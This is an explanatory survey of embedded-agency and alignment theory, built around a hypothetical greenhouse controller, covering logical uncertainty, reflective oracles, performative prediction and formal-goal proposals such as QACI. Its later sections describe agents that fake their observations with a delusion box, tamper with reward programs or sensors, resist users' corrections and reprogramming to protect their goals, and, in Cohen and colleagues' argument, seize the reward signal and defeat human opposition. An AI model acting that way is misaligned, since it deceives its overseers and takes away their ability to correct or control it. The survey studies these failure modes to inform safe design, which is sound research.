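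Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and updating them as proofs arrive does not solve the problem, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. By an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be fully consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable agent therefore has to start with an inconsistent assignment, and none of its hypotheses is correct. As it proves more theorems, its beliefs can swing wildly, as they did for the agent watching the coin.

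The usual standard of consistency requires that nobody can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this standard to cover only bets that somebody could find by a quick enough calculation. Demski and Garrabrant call this an early attempt at a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Concepts that a better model may not contain

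An embedded agent has to think in terms of large objects such as plants and heaters. It may also use several models at different levels of detail, and these may contradict one another. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch between them or how to translate from one to another.

An agent urgently needs to translate its objective when the objective depends on a concept that its new model lacks. Suppose the growers replace the thermometer score with a rule that rewards the controller for every healthy plant. The controller later adopts a more accurate model that describes the greenhouse as cells, water and chemical reactions. This model has no term for "healthy plant", so the controller has to decide which arrangements of cells qualify. Several definitions might classify every plant in the growers' records the same way but differ on whether to count a mass of living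 tissue that never flowers, which the controller might find easier to grow.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "ontological crisis" for a change of model that removes the things an agent values. They observe that people's values seem to concern only high-level things, which lets those values survive great changes in our understanding of physics. People still cared about chairs after learning that they are made of atoms. This gives some reason for hope, but it does not provide a rule for carrying an objective from one model to the next.

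### When the universal prior covers the agent's own actions

AIXI's prior assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which it treats as inputs. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have the same programs predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts, and predicts each percept from everything before it, including the agent's latest action.

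If the programs an agent uses to model the world also predict its own actions, those actions count as evidence about the world. When the agent turns on the heaters, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted this, and so to their temperature forecasts. This resembles evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause.

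Joint AIXI is still uncomputable, so no program among its hypotheses generates its actions, and the usual proofs that a Bayesian learns the truth do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and test the prior on a very simple environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the next percept copies it. They use an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never settles on predicting the copy. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. In ordinary AIXI that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the short program "copy the action" is always right and its weight never falls. The harmful sequence has to be uncomputable, because otherwise a single program would generate the entire history and joint AIXI would learn it.

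The prior allows this because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Normalising the prior means dividing each probability by their sum. If 0 has a probability of 0.6 and 1 has 0.2, they become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches one in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

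Together, the two results show that the unnormalised prior fails in the copying environment because it keeps assigning probability to the possibility that no further percept will arrive. If it kept favouring the wrong percept, normalising would not help. It is an open problem whether normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The failure is also limited, because joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that an adversary would need. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Researchers had generally assumed that this simple way of embedding AIXI fails, but the theorem confirms this only when an adversary chooses the actions.

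### Reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves

Joint AIXI's difficulty arises because the agent is harder to compute than anything it considers. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, which makes it possible to put the agent and the programs it considers on the same level of computability. The oracle answers questions of the form "is this program's probability of outputting A greater than p?" The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the answer may be random. The programs can use random numbers and query the oracle, even about themselves.

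*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how the oracle handles a program that tries to contradict its own prediction. The program queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting A is greater than one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. A definite yes would be wrong because the program would then output B, and a definite no would be wrong because it would output A. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs each letter with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

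A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider every program that uses the oracle, including itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used this to model several agents learning about one another. Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth", and it is harder to obtain in games because each player's set of hypotheses has to include players who are reasoning about that set. Wyeth and colleagues complete the solution by proving that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of a known, repeated game. In a game where one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though the theory doesn't require them to randomise.

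Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on each answer, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the guess is. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they regard its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already calculate everything has little to gain from a faster computer. Another drawback is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people or independently built machines, but more plausible for a single agent that predicts itself.

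Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an agent of that kind. It is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, so it learns to predict both. It picks the immediate action that would lead to the best outcome if it then behaved as it expects itself to, rather than planning a long sequence of actions. The original proof that its performance approaches AIXI's assumed that the agent's policy was among the policies it considered, but did not construct a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set with a reflective oracle.

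The proof also needed a technical condition on how the agent would behave in situations it does not reach. Kim and Lee remove this condition by having the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability, much like the remedy for the $5 and $10 problem. They also use this technique in a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action over the next several steps, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. But its hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which depends on how it acts and therefore on the hypotheses. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to show that this requirement can be met.

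Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it can't learn about one from the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and their prior gives more weight to simpler universes. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated agents take 2,000. The prior therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble this one, so the agent's own choices are evidence about what the others will choose.

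This changes how the agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe cooperate with a copy, because an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to do the same. Philosophers who judge actions only by their causal effects would reject this reasoning, since choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate. The mathematics shows how such an agent behaves, given its beliefs, but does not settle whether those philosophers are right. It also assumes that these agents, like the others built on reflective oracles, have unlimited computation.

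Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes furthest in removing the boundary between agent and world. In its most extreme version, the agent is a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment, and the environment can alter those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory measures an agent's intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who chooses, from outside the world, which agent to place in it. The agent itself can be small, but the theory still requires unlimited reasoning by the designer.

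Infra-Bayesian methods, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed, instead allow a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. For example, the hypothesis that the coin's probability of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3 is true of a fair coin. An agent that holds it refuses both of the losing bets, since at worst each $1 bet returns only 60 cents on average. The drawback is that the agent's caution also makes it refuse some good bets, such as a $1 bet that returns $2.50 on heads, which is worth $1.25 with a fair coin but only 83 cents in the worst case. A set of distributions can describe a world that the agent knows only in part, but it does not by itself reduce the calculation needed to find the best action.

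### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have approached the same limits from the practical side. Javed and Sutton (2024) named the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is much bigger than the agent. A small agent may be unable to store the best fixed policy, and may do better to keep adjusting an approximate one to the part of the world it is currently in. The greenhouse controller might keep a simple model that suits the present month and revise it as the seasons change, instead of looking for one model that covers the whole year.

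Earlier versions of this idea imposed an explicit limit, such as a cap on the agent's memory or on the information it can retain. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment. The environment is a system with simple local rules that can simulate any computer, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such a system. However large that region is, its capacity is finite, so there are patterns of behaviour it cannot produce.

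Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that if an agent with a goal they call interactivity ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. The goal is to behave in ways that are complex but predictable from the agent's past. Formally, interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past behaviour. If the first program takes 1,000 bits and the second takes 200, interactivity is 800. Repeating one action forever scores close to zero because it is so simple, and so does random behaviour, because the past does not help to predict it.

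Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so the agents in the paper's experiments maximise an approximation based on prediction errors. Each agent observes only its own actions, and must keep producing behaviour that it can predict only by continuing to learn. Networks with purely linear layers continued to do this, and did better as the researchers made them larger. The performance of the standard nonlinear networks used in deep learning collapsed. The task therefore shows that a learning method can fail to keep learning even when the objective rewards it.

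The proof that learning must never stop depends heavily on the choice of goal. The approximation compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen one, so it is zero by definition once learning ends. A controller rewarded for high thermometer readings has a different goal, and a fixed policy might work well in a greenhouse that changes little. If the greenhouse keeps changing in ways the controller's model doesn't capture, the controller must keep learning after the growers have finished testing it, and by spring its policy may differ from the one they approved in autumn.

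## How proxy failure changes when the agent can act on its own measurements

A controller that keeps learning about its greenhouse will eventually learn about the thermometers, the wires and the program that averages the readings, because they are in the greenhouse too. If a dualistic agent such as Alexei plays well and the designers are still unhappy, it is because the game's score U differs from V. An embedded agent can fail in four more ways: it can interfere with the process that computes U, choose a plan because its model overestimates the plan's value, make forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, or damage the machine it runs on.

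### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied four idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, that can alter what they observe. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between each agent and its environment. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can pass the next observation on unchanged or replace it. In the greenhouse, the box might be a small computer that the controller can reprogram, placed on the cable from the thermometers.

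One of the agents maximises reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the delusion box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Ring and Orseau calculate how high p, the agent's confidence that the box exists, must be for it to do this. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Leaving it alone gives at most pr + (1 − p), where r is the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. This upper limit assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time p passes 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. According to the forum entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

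An agent that pursues a goal judges from its observations whether it has reached the goal, and it prefers to reach it sooner, so it fakes the right observations whenever that is quicker than doing the work. An agent that wants to predict its observations feeds itself a simple, repetitive sequence. Only the agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment has no lasting use for faking its observations, because it learns nothing from those it has written itself.

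Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to one that already knows how its environment works. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. A greenhouse controller designed only to learn might freeze the seedlings to find out when they die, so this kind of agent would be a poor choice for the greenhouse.

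### Tampering with the reward program or with its inputs

A greenhouse controller rewarded for high average thermometer readings could rewrite the program that averages them, or it could blow hot air at the thermometers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls the first "reward function tampering" and the second "input tampering". Neither term applies if the controller heats the whole greenhouse until the crop wilts, because the thermometers and the program are working as intended and the mistake lies in what the growers chose to reward.

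To prevent reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, not by the reward it would eventually receive. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because the current version scores the plan to rewrite it. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-improving programs, and Demski and Garrabrant credit Daniel Dewey with a similar one. This doesn't prevent input tampering, because the current function still gives a high score to readings from heated thermometers. For that problem, Everitt and colleagues take up Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations.

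The table gives the score of four plans, in °C, under each approach.

| Plan | Score the controller would receive | Present program applied to predicted readings | Present program applied to estimated air temperature around the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the plants to 25 °C | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Make the program report 1,000 and turn off the heaters | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Blow hot air at the thermometers | 50 | 50 | 12 |
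| Heat the whole greenhouse to 45 °C | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A greenhouse controller that maximises the score it receives rewrites the program that calculates the score. If the controller instead judges plans by applying the current program to predicted thermometer readings, it heats the thermometers. If it applies the program to its own estimate of the air temperature around the plants, it heats the whole greenhouse to 45 °C and kills the crop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

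The growers may want to correct the reward function later, and a controller that judges plans by its present reward function can have a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

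Whether an agent that judges plans by its present function avoids correction depends on what it assumes about its future behaviour. Suppose the agent collects rocks, and the user would correct it to collect diamonds. If it foresees that the correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and goes on collecting them. If it plans as though it would always follow its present function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

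Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward function and cannot steer what they will conclude. Such an agent might treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed intention, or estimate what the user would have asked for if the agent had followed a safe default policy. It can prepare for corrections. However, if an agent treats corrections as evidence, its designers must specify how those corrections relate to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. It may also seek information by objectionable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

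These results rest on assumptions that are hard for an embedded agent to meet. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the greenhouse computer warms the thermometer above it, a slower reward program would raise the readings, so the controller would have a reason to install one even if it judged the plan by the present program. Everitt and colleagues also assume well-defined channels for actions and observations, which dualistic agents have. They accept that their assumptions about the reward function may not fully hold in many settings, but argue that stating them lets designers judge each case.

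### Plans that exploit errors in the model

The greenhouse controller has to predict each plan's score with an imperfect model. When it compares many plans, it tends to pick one whose score the model overestimates. This is the optimiser's curse again, but the error is now between predicted and actual U, so it remains even if U matches V perfectly.

Suppose the growers have found a perfect proxy, so that U = V, and that V has a standard normal distribution across the possible schedules. The controller's model predicts V exactly for 99% of schedules. For the other 1%, perhaps those that open the vents in an order nobody has tried, the prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 5.

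| Schedules compared (n) | Share of chosen schedules that the model misjudges | Average predicted V | Average actual V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 27% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 12.8 | 0.5 |

With ten schedules to choose from, the errors hardly matter. With 1,000, the controller nearly always picks one of the few that its model gets wrong, and the crop does worse than with ten. The growers cannot fix this by improving U, which is already perfect. They could improve the model, but searching more schedules would undo much of the benefit. If the model got only one schedule in 1,000 wrong, the controller would pick such a schedule only 23% of the time when choosing from 1,000, but 89% of the time when choosing from 10,000.

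The errors in this example are random, so the average V stays above zero. Real models are likely to be least accurate about plans unlike anything in their data, and some of those plans are dangerous. The controller can correct some errors by trying a schedule and observing the result, but not if the first trial kills the crop.

Hibbard's remedy for input tampering has the same weakness, because it relies on the agent's beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the remedy but concedes that it requires an accurate model. Its example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may die trying to dry their hair. An agent with a model that inaccurate would fail in simpler ways than reward tampering.

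Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately simple agent in which one part forms beliefs and another acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, it may score higher by making the belief-forming part inaccurate than by changing the world. Growers who gave their controller a faster planner without improving its model could therefore end up with worse schedules.

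### Forecasts that change the outcome

A model that was accurate when tested can become inaccurate once people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on new data, and the paper examines when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

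Suppose the growers bring out draught-sensitive plants when the controller forecasts a warm day, and keep the vents shut. The warmer the forecast, the longer the vents stay shut, and the afternoon temperature is 10 °C plus half the forecast. Each evening, the controller uses the observed temperature as its next forecast. A forecast of 30 °C leads to 25 °C, a forecast of 25 °C leads to 22.5 °C, and the forecasts approach 20 °C, where forecast and outcome agree. The distance from 20 °C halves every day.

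If the growers react more strongly and the factor is 1.2, a forecast of 30 °C leads to 46, then 65.2, then about 88 °C. The only forecast that would come true is −50 °C, and every refit moves the controller further from it. In a real greenhouse, the rise would end once the vents were shut all day. If that happened at 45 °C, the controller would settle on a perfectly accurate forecast of 45 °C, and the crop would die.

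Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version, in which retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the most that the distribution of the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss is the penalty for errors; γ measures how strongly it curves upwards, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For a forecast of one number with a squared-error loss, γ/β equals 1, so retraining converges when the factor is 0.5. If ε reaches the limit, or the loss lacks these properties, retraining can fail to converge. It also fails with the growers who open the door whenever the forecast is above 25 °C, because the forecasts alternate for ever between 20 and 30 °C.

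*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Suppose the afternoon temperature were 44 minus 1.2 times the forecast. Refitting to the latest day would make the forecasts swing ever more widely around 20 °C, whereas refitting to the average of the last two days would bring them to 20 °C. Averaging two days would not make the forecasts converge if the temperature were 10 plus 1.2 times the forecast, because the errors would all go in the same direction.

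A stable forecast does not necessarily have the smallest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which is also the resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 66.7% has a lower expected squared error, even though it makes the chance of heads only 63.3%. Exaggerating lowers the expected error because it makes the coin less random and so easier to predict. A forecaster that understood its influence and cared only about its error would therefore have a reason to change the world it was forecasting.

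### An agent that leaves out its own hardware

The controller's computer is inside the greenhouse, where heat can damage it. A controller that treats its own policy as fixed, as AIXI does, would not foresee how such damage would change its decisions. Suppose the plan with the highest predicted readings sends hot air past the computer. The controller follows the plan, expecting to keep adjusting the heaters, but the computer fails while they are at full power. The controller cannot learn from this mistake because it makes no more decisions.

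*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. That foresight conflicts with the design that let the user correct the agent on the grid. A controller that plans as though it will always follow its current reward function does not resist the growers' corrections, but it also has no reason to protect that function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether the designers care more about being able to correct the agent or about having it protect its reward function.

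An agent that does represent its own hardware has a reason to defend it. Ring and Orseau extended their model so that the environment could read and overwrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible change turns the reward maximiser into a "simpleton" that sets the delusion box to show no reward. The original agent gets full reward for as long as its code is intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, if it already knows its environment, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The agent replaces only its reward signal, so it can still watch for threats. Such a controller would keep its computer cool, but it would also try to stop the growers from reprogramming it.

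### Pointing an objective at the world

To define U over the plants themselves, the growers would need a reward function that can read the controller's beliefs about plants. Further training can change how the controller stores those beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. If an ontological crisis leaves the controller with a new model that has no term for "healthy plant", it could keep its old concepts for the objective and use the new model only to make better predictions, but it would still need a way to translate between the two.

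The growers could instead refer to health indirectly, as whatever they would call healthy. Demski and Garrabrant call the general aim "stable pointers to value". Such a pointer would direct the agent to what people value without giving it a reason to interfere with what the pointer refers to. If programmers press a button when they approve of something, a reward maximiser has a reason to seize the button, and moving the button into a box inside the agent gives the agent a reason to take control of the box.

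If the agent judges plans by its current estimate of what people value, these reasons disappear. The agent still has to identify people correctly, and changing what they want may be easier than providing it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a drug that makes people care only about taking it. If the greenhouse controller had learned that the growers call green plants healthy, it might have the simpler option of switching to green lamps. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure whether to call such failures extremal Goodhart, causal Goodhart or a fifth kind.

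The source of the feedback also matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a situation that corrupts its feedback can be rated as good. Demski and Garrabrant describe a "decoupled" alternative from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, in which feedback about one situation comes from another. For example, growers who examined a cut leaf in their office would not be misled by the lamps, as long as the controller could not affect the office too.

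### Whether advanced agents would take control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that learns its goal from its observations would have a reason to intervene in how it gets its reward. Writing in The Decoder, they say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument needs the following premises:

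1. The agent plans in an environment it does not fully know, and uses its observations to work out what its goal is.
2. Those observations are ambiguous. When the growers send a large reward, the warm plants may have satisfied them, or the sending of the reward may itself have been what satisfied them.
3. Nothing in the agent's design strongly favours the explanation that people intended.
4. The agent finds it worthwhile to test the explanations, or to act on the possibility that only the reward signal matters.
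5. Some action available to the agent would give it control of the signal.
6. If people try to prevent this, the agent can defeat them.

Suppose the controller is 90% confident that reward depends on the warmth of the plants, and 10% confident that it depends only on the number the thermometers send. It heats only the thermometers, and the reward rises. If this had a 1% chance under the plant explanation and was certain under the signal explanation, the controller's confidence in the signal explanation goes from 10% to about 92%. Every reward the controller receives comes through the signal, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the signal explanation.

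Designers might therefore try to make the third premise false by building in a strong preference for the intended explanation. An agent that already believed that heated thermometers are unreliable would learn nothing about its goal from the experiment, but its designers would have to specify in advance which evidence it should distrust. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other approaches, including myopia (making the agent care only about the near future) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a goal from people's behaviour), and raise concerns about each.

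The fifth premise fails for a system with only a few simple actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, which summarises the argument, adds that internet access could make many complex actions possible. It compares the contest in the sixth premise to playing Go against AlphaGo, a program that plays far better than people. The comparison assumes that people would let the contest begin on roughly equal terms, but they may control the agent's hardware and decide what it can access.

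The main reply to the argument is that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and the comparison with evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants, yet many people use contraception. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that a search for a system that makes pizza may produce one that enjoys kneading dough. A controller trained on thermometer readings might end up aiming to run the heaters. It would then have no reason to touch the thermometers, but it might still be bad for the crop.

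This reply does not apply to an agent that explicitly compares plans by their predicted reward, as AIXI does. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their results do not show whether ordinary training produces such an agent.

Recent evidence bears mainly on the fifth premise. Evaluators have recorded AI systems interfering with the process that scores them, so some systems can find such actions in some settings. This does not establish that the systems want reward, because a habit of passing tests by any available means could produce the same behaviour. The ambiguity in the second premise is a logical point that does not depend on experiments. The sixth premise is still a forecast about systems far more capable, relative to their overseers, than today's.

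Even if the reply is right about what trained systems want, it rules out only one motive for tampering. A system with some other goal may still tamper with its score to avoid correction. A planner that ranks schedules by their predicted readings can also choose one that tampers with the measurement, even if it has no motive to do so.

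## Proposals to give an AI a purely mathematical goal

An objective such as "keep the plants healthy" may lose its meaning if the controller's model of the world changes. In 2023 Tamsin Leake, founder of a small European research group called Orthogonal, proposed instead giving an AI a formal goal, an objective written entirely in mathematics, with no terms for the AI to interpret. Nobody has built such an AI, so the only evidence for or against the proposal is argument.

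### A goal that stays the same as the AI learns

Leake, writing as carado, set out the reasoning in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023). Under the plan, the designers first find a mathematical expression that would lead to good actions if a reasoner with unlimited computing power maximised it exactly. They then build a bounded AI that approximates this exact maximisation well enough for its actions to be satisfactory.

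The argument for using mathematics is that mathematical facts, unlike an AI's concepts, do not change as the AI learns. A controller that adopts a new theory of plant biology may classify different plants as healthy. By contrast, learning can improve its estimate of the thousandth digit of pi but cannot change the digit. Leake wants a goal that is right for any AI above some level of ability, even if a weaker AI would pursue it badly.

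The growers have no mathematical expression for crop health. Leake proposes an expression that refers instead to what particular people would say if asked. Leake calls the device for doing this a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI.

### Asking a question that nobody asked

In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake develops the idea gradually. Leake and Persson give the full mathematics in a companion post. In the greenhouse, QACI would work as follows:

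1. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a file containing several gigabytes of random bits.
2. A grower opens the file. If it contained a question, she would spend about a week on it and save her answer in a second file. She sees only random bits, so she has nothing to answer.
3. The designers write a formula that covers all possible worlds and includes a rule for finding the random file in them.
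4. The formula replaces the random bits with a question, such as "How should we score heating plans?", and follows the altered world forward until the grower saves her answer.
5. Her answer is itself a piece of mathematics, which gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1.

The altered week never happens. The formula only defines what the grower would have written, and the AI has to estimate it.

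For the third step, Leake imagines a single program that runs every possible computation, including one that amounts to our universe. The formula weights step n of this program roughly in proportion to 1/n², so later steps count less. It then uses a pair of smaller programs to locate the file. The first splits the complete state of a world into the file and everything else. The second combines everything else with a different file of the same length to make a new world. The pair counts only if the first of the pair, applied to the new world, finds the new file. Pairs get more weight if they are simple and quick to run, and if the new world has much the same past as the original.

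Without these conditions, a program could contain its own copy of the file and output it without examining the world. Such a program would fail the test with the new file. It would also be very long, since one gigabyte is eight billion bits. If each bit halves a program's weight, the copy alone reduces the weight to 2 to the power of minus eight billion. A 100,000-bit program that reads the file from a computer's memory would have vastly more weight.

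The formula identifies data rather than plants or people because a string of bits either matches or doesn't, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be.

A week is a short time to decide how to score every possible action, so Leake lets the grower's answer call QACI again. She can pass her notes to another version of herself, who gets a new week, and so on. She can also set up a large network of such weeks, so that the others can continue if a truck hits her in one of them. Her answer can include a calculation too long for any real computer, with the result appearing in the next question, because the formula only has to define the result.

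The final score of an action a is

U(a) = the sum of w(h) × s_h(a) over all hypotheses h.

Each hypothesis h specifies which universe is ours and where in it the files are. Its weight is w(h), and s_h(a) is the score that the grower's answer would give action a if h were true. Leake and Persson consider replacing this weighted average with a bargaining rule because of hostile hypotheses.

### One action, and a score that takes no input

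A controller can raise its thermometer score by heating the thermometers. In Leake's design, the program that defines the score is deterministic and ignores all input, so each action's score is a fixed mathematical fact. Tampering with a sensor or threatening the growers would not change it. The week in question comes before the AI's launch, so the AI cannot influence what the grower would have written. The designers choose the first question, which prevents the AI from asking one that would manipulate her.

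The AI returns one action and then halts. Leake suggests the action could be a command for people to run on a Linux computer. Because the AI never acts again, it has no later observations to falsify or future rewards to protect, but it also cannot correct a mistake.

Leake expects the AI to use its one action to build and launch a better AI, which would then act over time. This second AI would be fully embedded in the world, with sensors it could tamper with and hardware that could fail. In a reply to critics, Leake argues that the first AI could foresee these dangers and, without first interacting with the world, design a successor robust enough to keep its goal indefinitely. The first AI would then have to solve the problems of embeddedness for its successor in a single attempt.

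Leake also says that the designers need not tell the AI that the formula describes its own world, so the AI would simply be solving a mathematical problem. But the formula has to pick out our world from all the others, so Leake and Persson add two large files of observations, which might include a copy of Wikipedia, an explanation of QACI and the AI's own code. An AI capable of estimating the score could probably work out from these files that the formula describes its own world. The design is therefore safe only if the AI's only aim is to return a high-scoring action, and Leake accepts that building such an AI is still hard.

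Leake's idea of referring to people as they were before the AI started comes from Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). As Leake describes it, PreDCA would have the AI locate itself among possible worlds and search for its "precursor", an agent that had a large causal influence on it. Further criteria should ensure that this agent is the intended user. The AI would then work out the user's utility function and maximise it. Leake worried that the search might pick out a nearby fly, or evolution, and designed QACI to look for a file instead. A file is easier to define, but QACI then depends on people being able to say what they want, which PreDCA would infer.

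### Estimating a number that nobody can calculate

Even if the formula U is fixed, it may differ from the intended goal V. The AI also cannot calculate U, since that would mean simulating whole universes, so it has to choose an action using its own estimate, which may differ from U's true value.

Leake responds to the second gap by arguing that people already make good guesses about the results of computations they could never run. For example, the question of what a person in the next room is thinking about could be phrased as a computation that starts at the beginning of the universe. Nobody could run this computation, but anyone who knows the person can say which answers are likely. An AI could do at least as well, if only by asking people.

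This shows that some estimates of this kind can be good on average. But an AI that picks the action with the highest estimate is still subject to the optimiser's curse, and a few badly overestimated commands among a million would be enough to mislead it. This can happen even if scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1 and the AI cannot change them.

Correcting for the curse would be unusually difficult here. The designers have nothing to check the AI's estimates against, because nobody knows the true value of U for any interesting action. The growers, by contrast, can learn how far to trust a controller by comparing its temperature forecasts with the temperatures that follow. The formula already includes the probabilities of different worlds, so the AI's remaining uncertainty is logical, and there is no settled theory of logical uncertainty. Because the AI acts only once, the designers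 would see the first evidence of an error after somebody had run the command.

A commenter on Leake's dialogue also objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all, because the scheme demands so much of it. The commenter would prefer a design whose abilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as they needed. Orthogonal answers that scoring actions, rather than whole worlds, would let a weaker system return something modest, such as written advice. That would help if people could judge the advice before following it.

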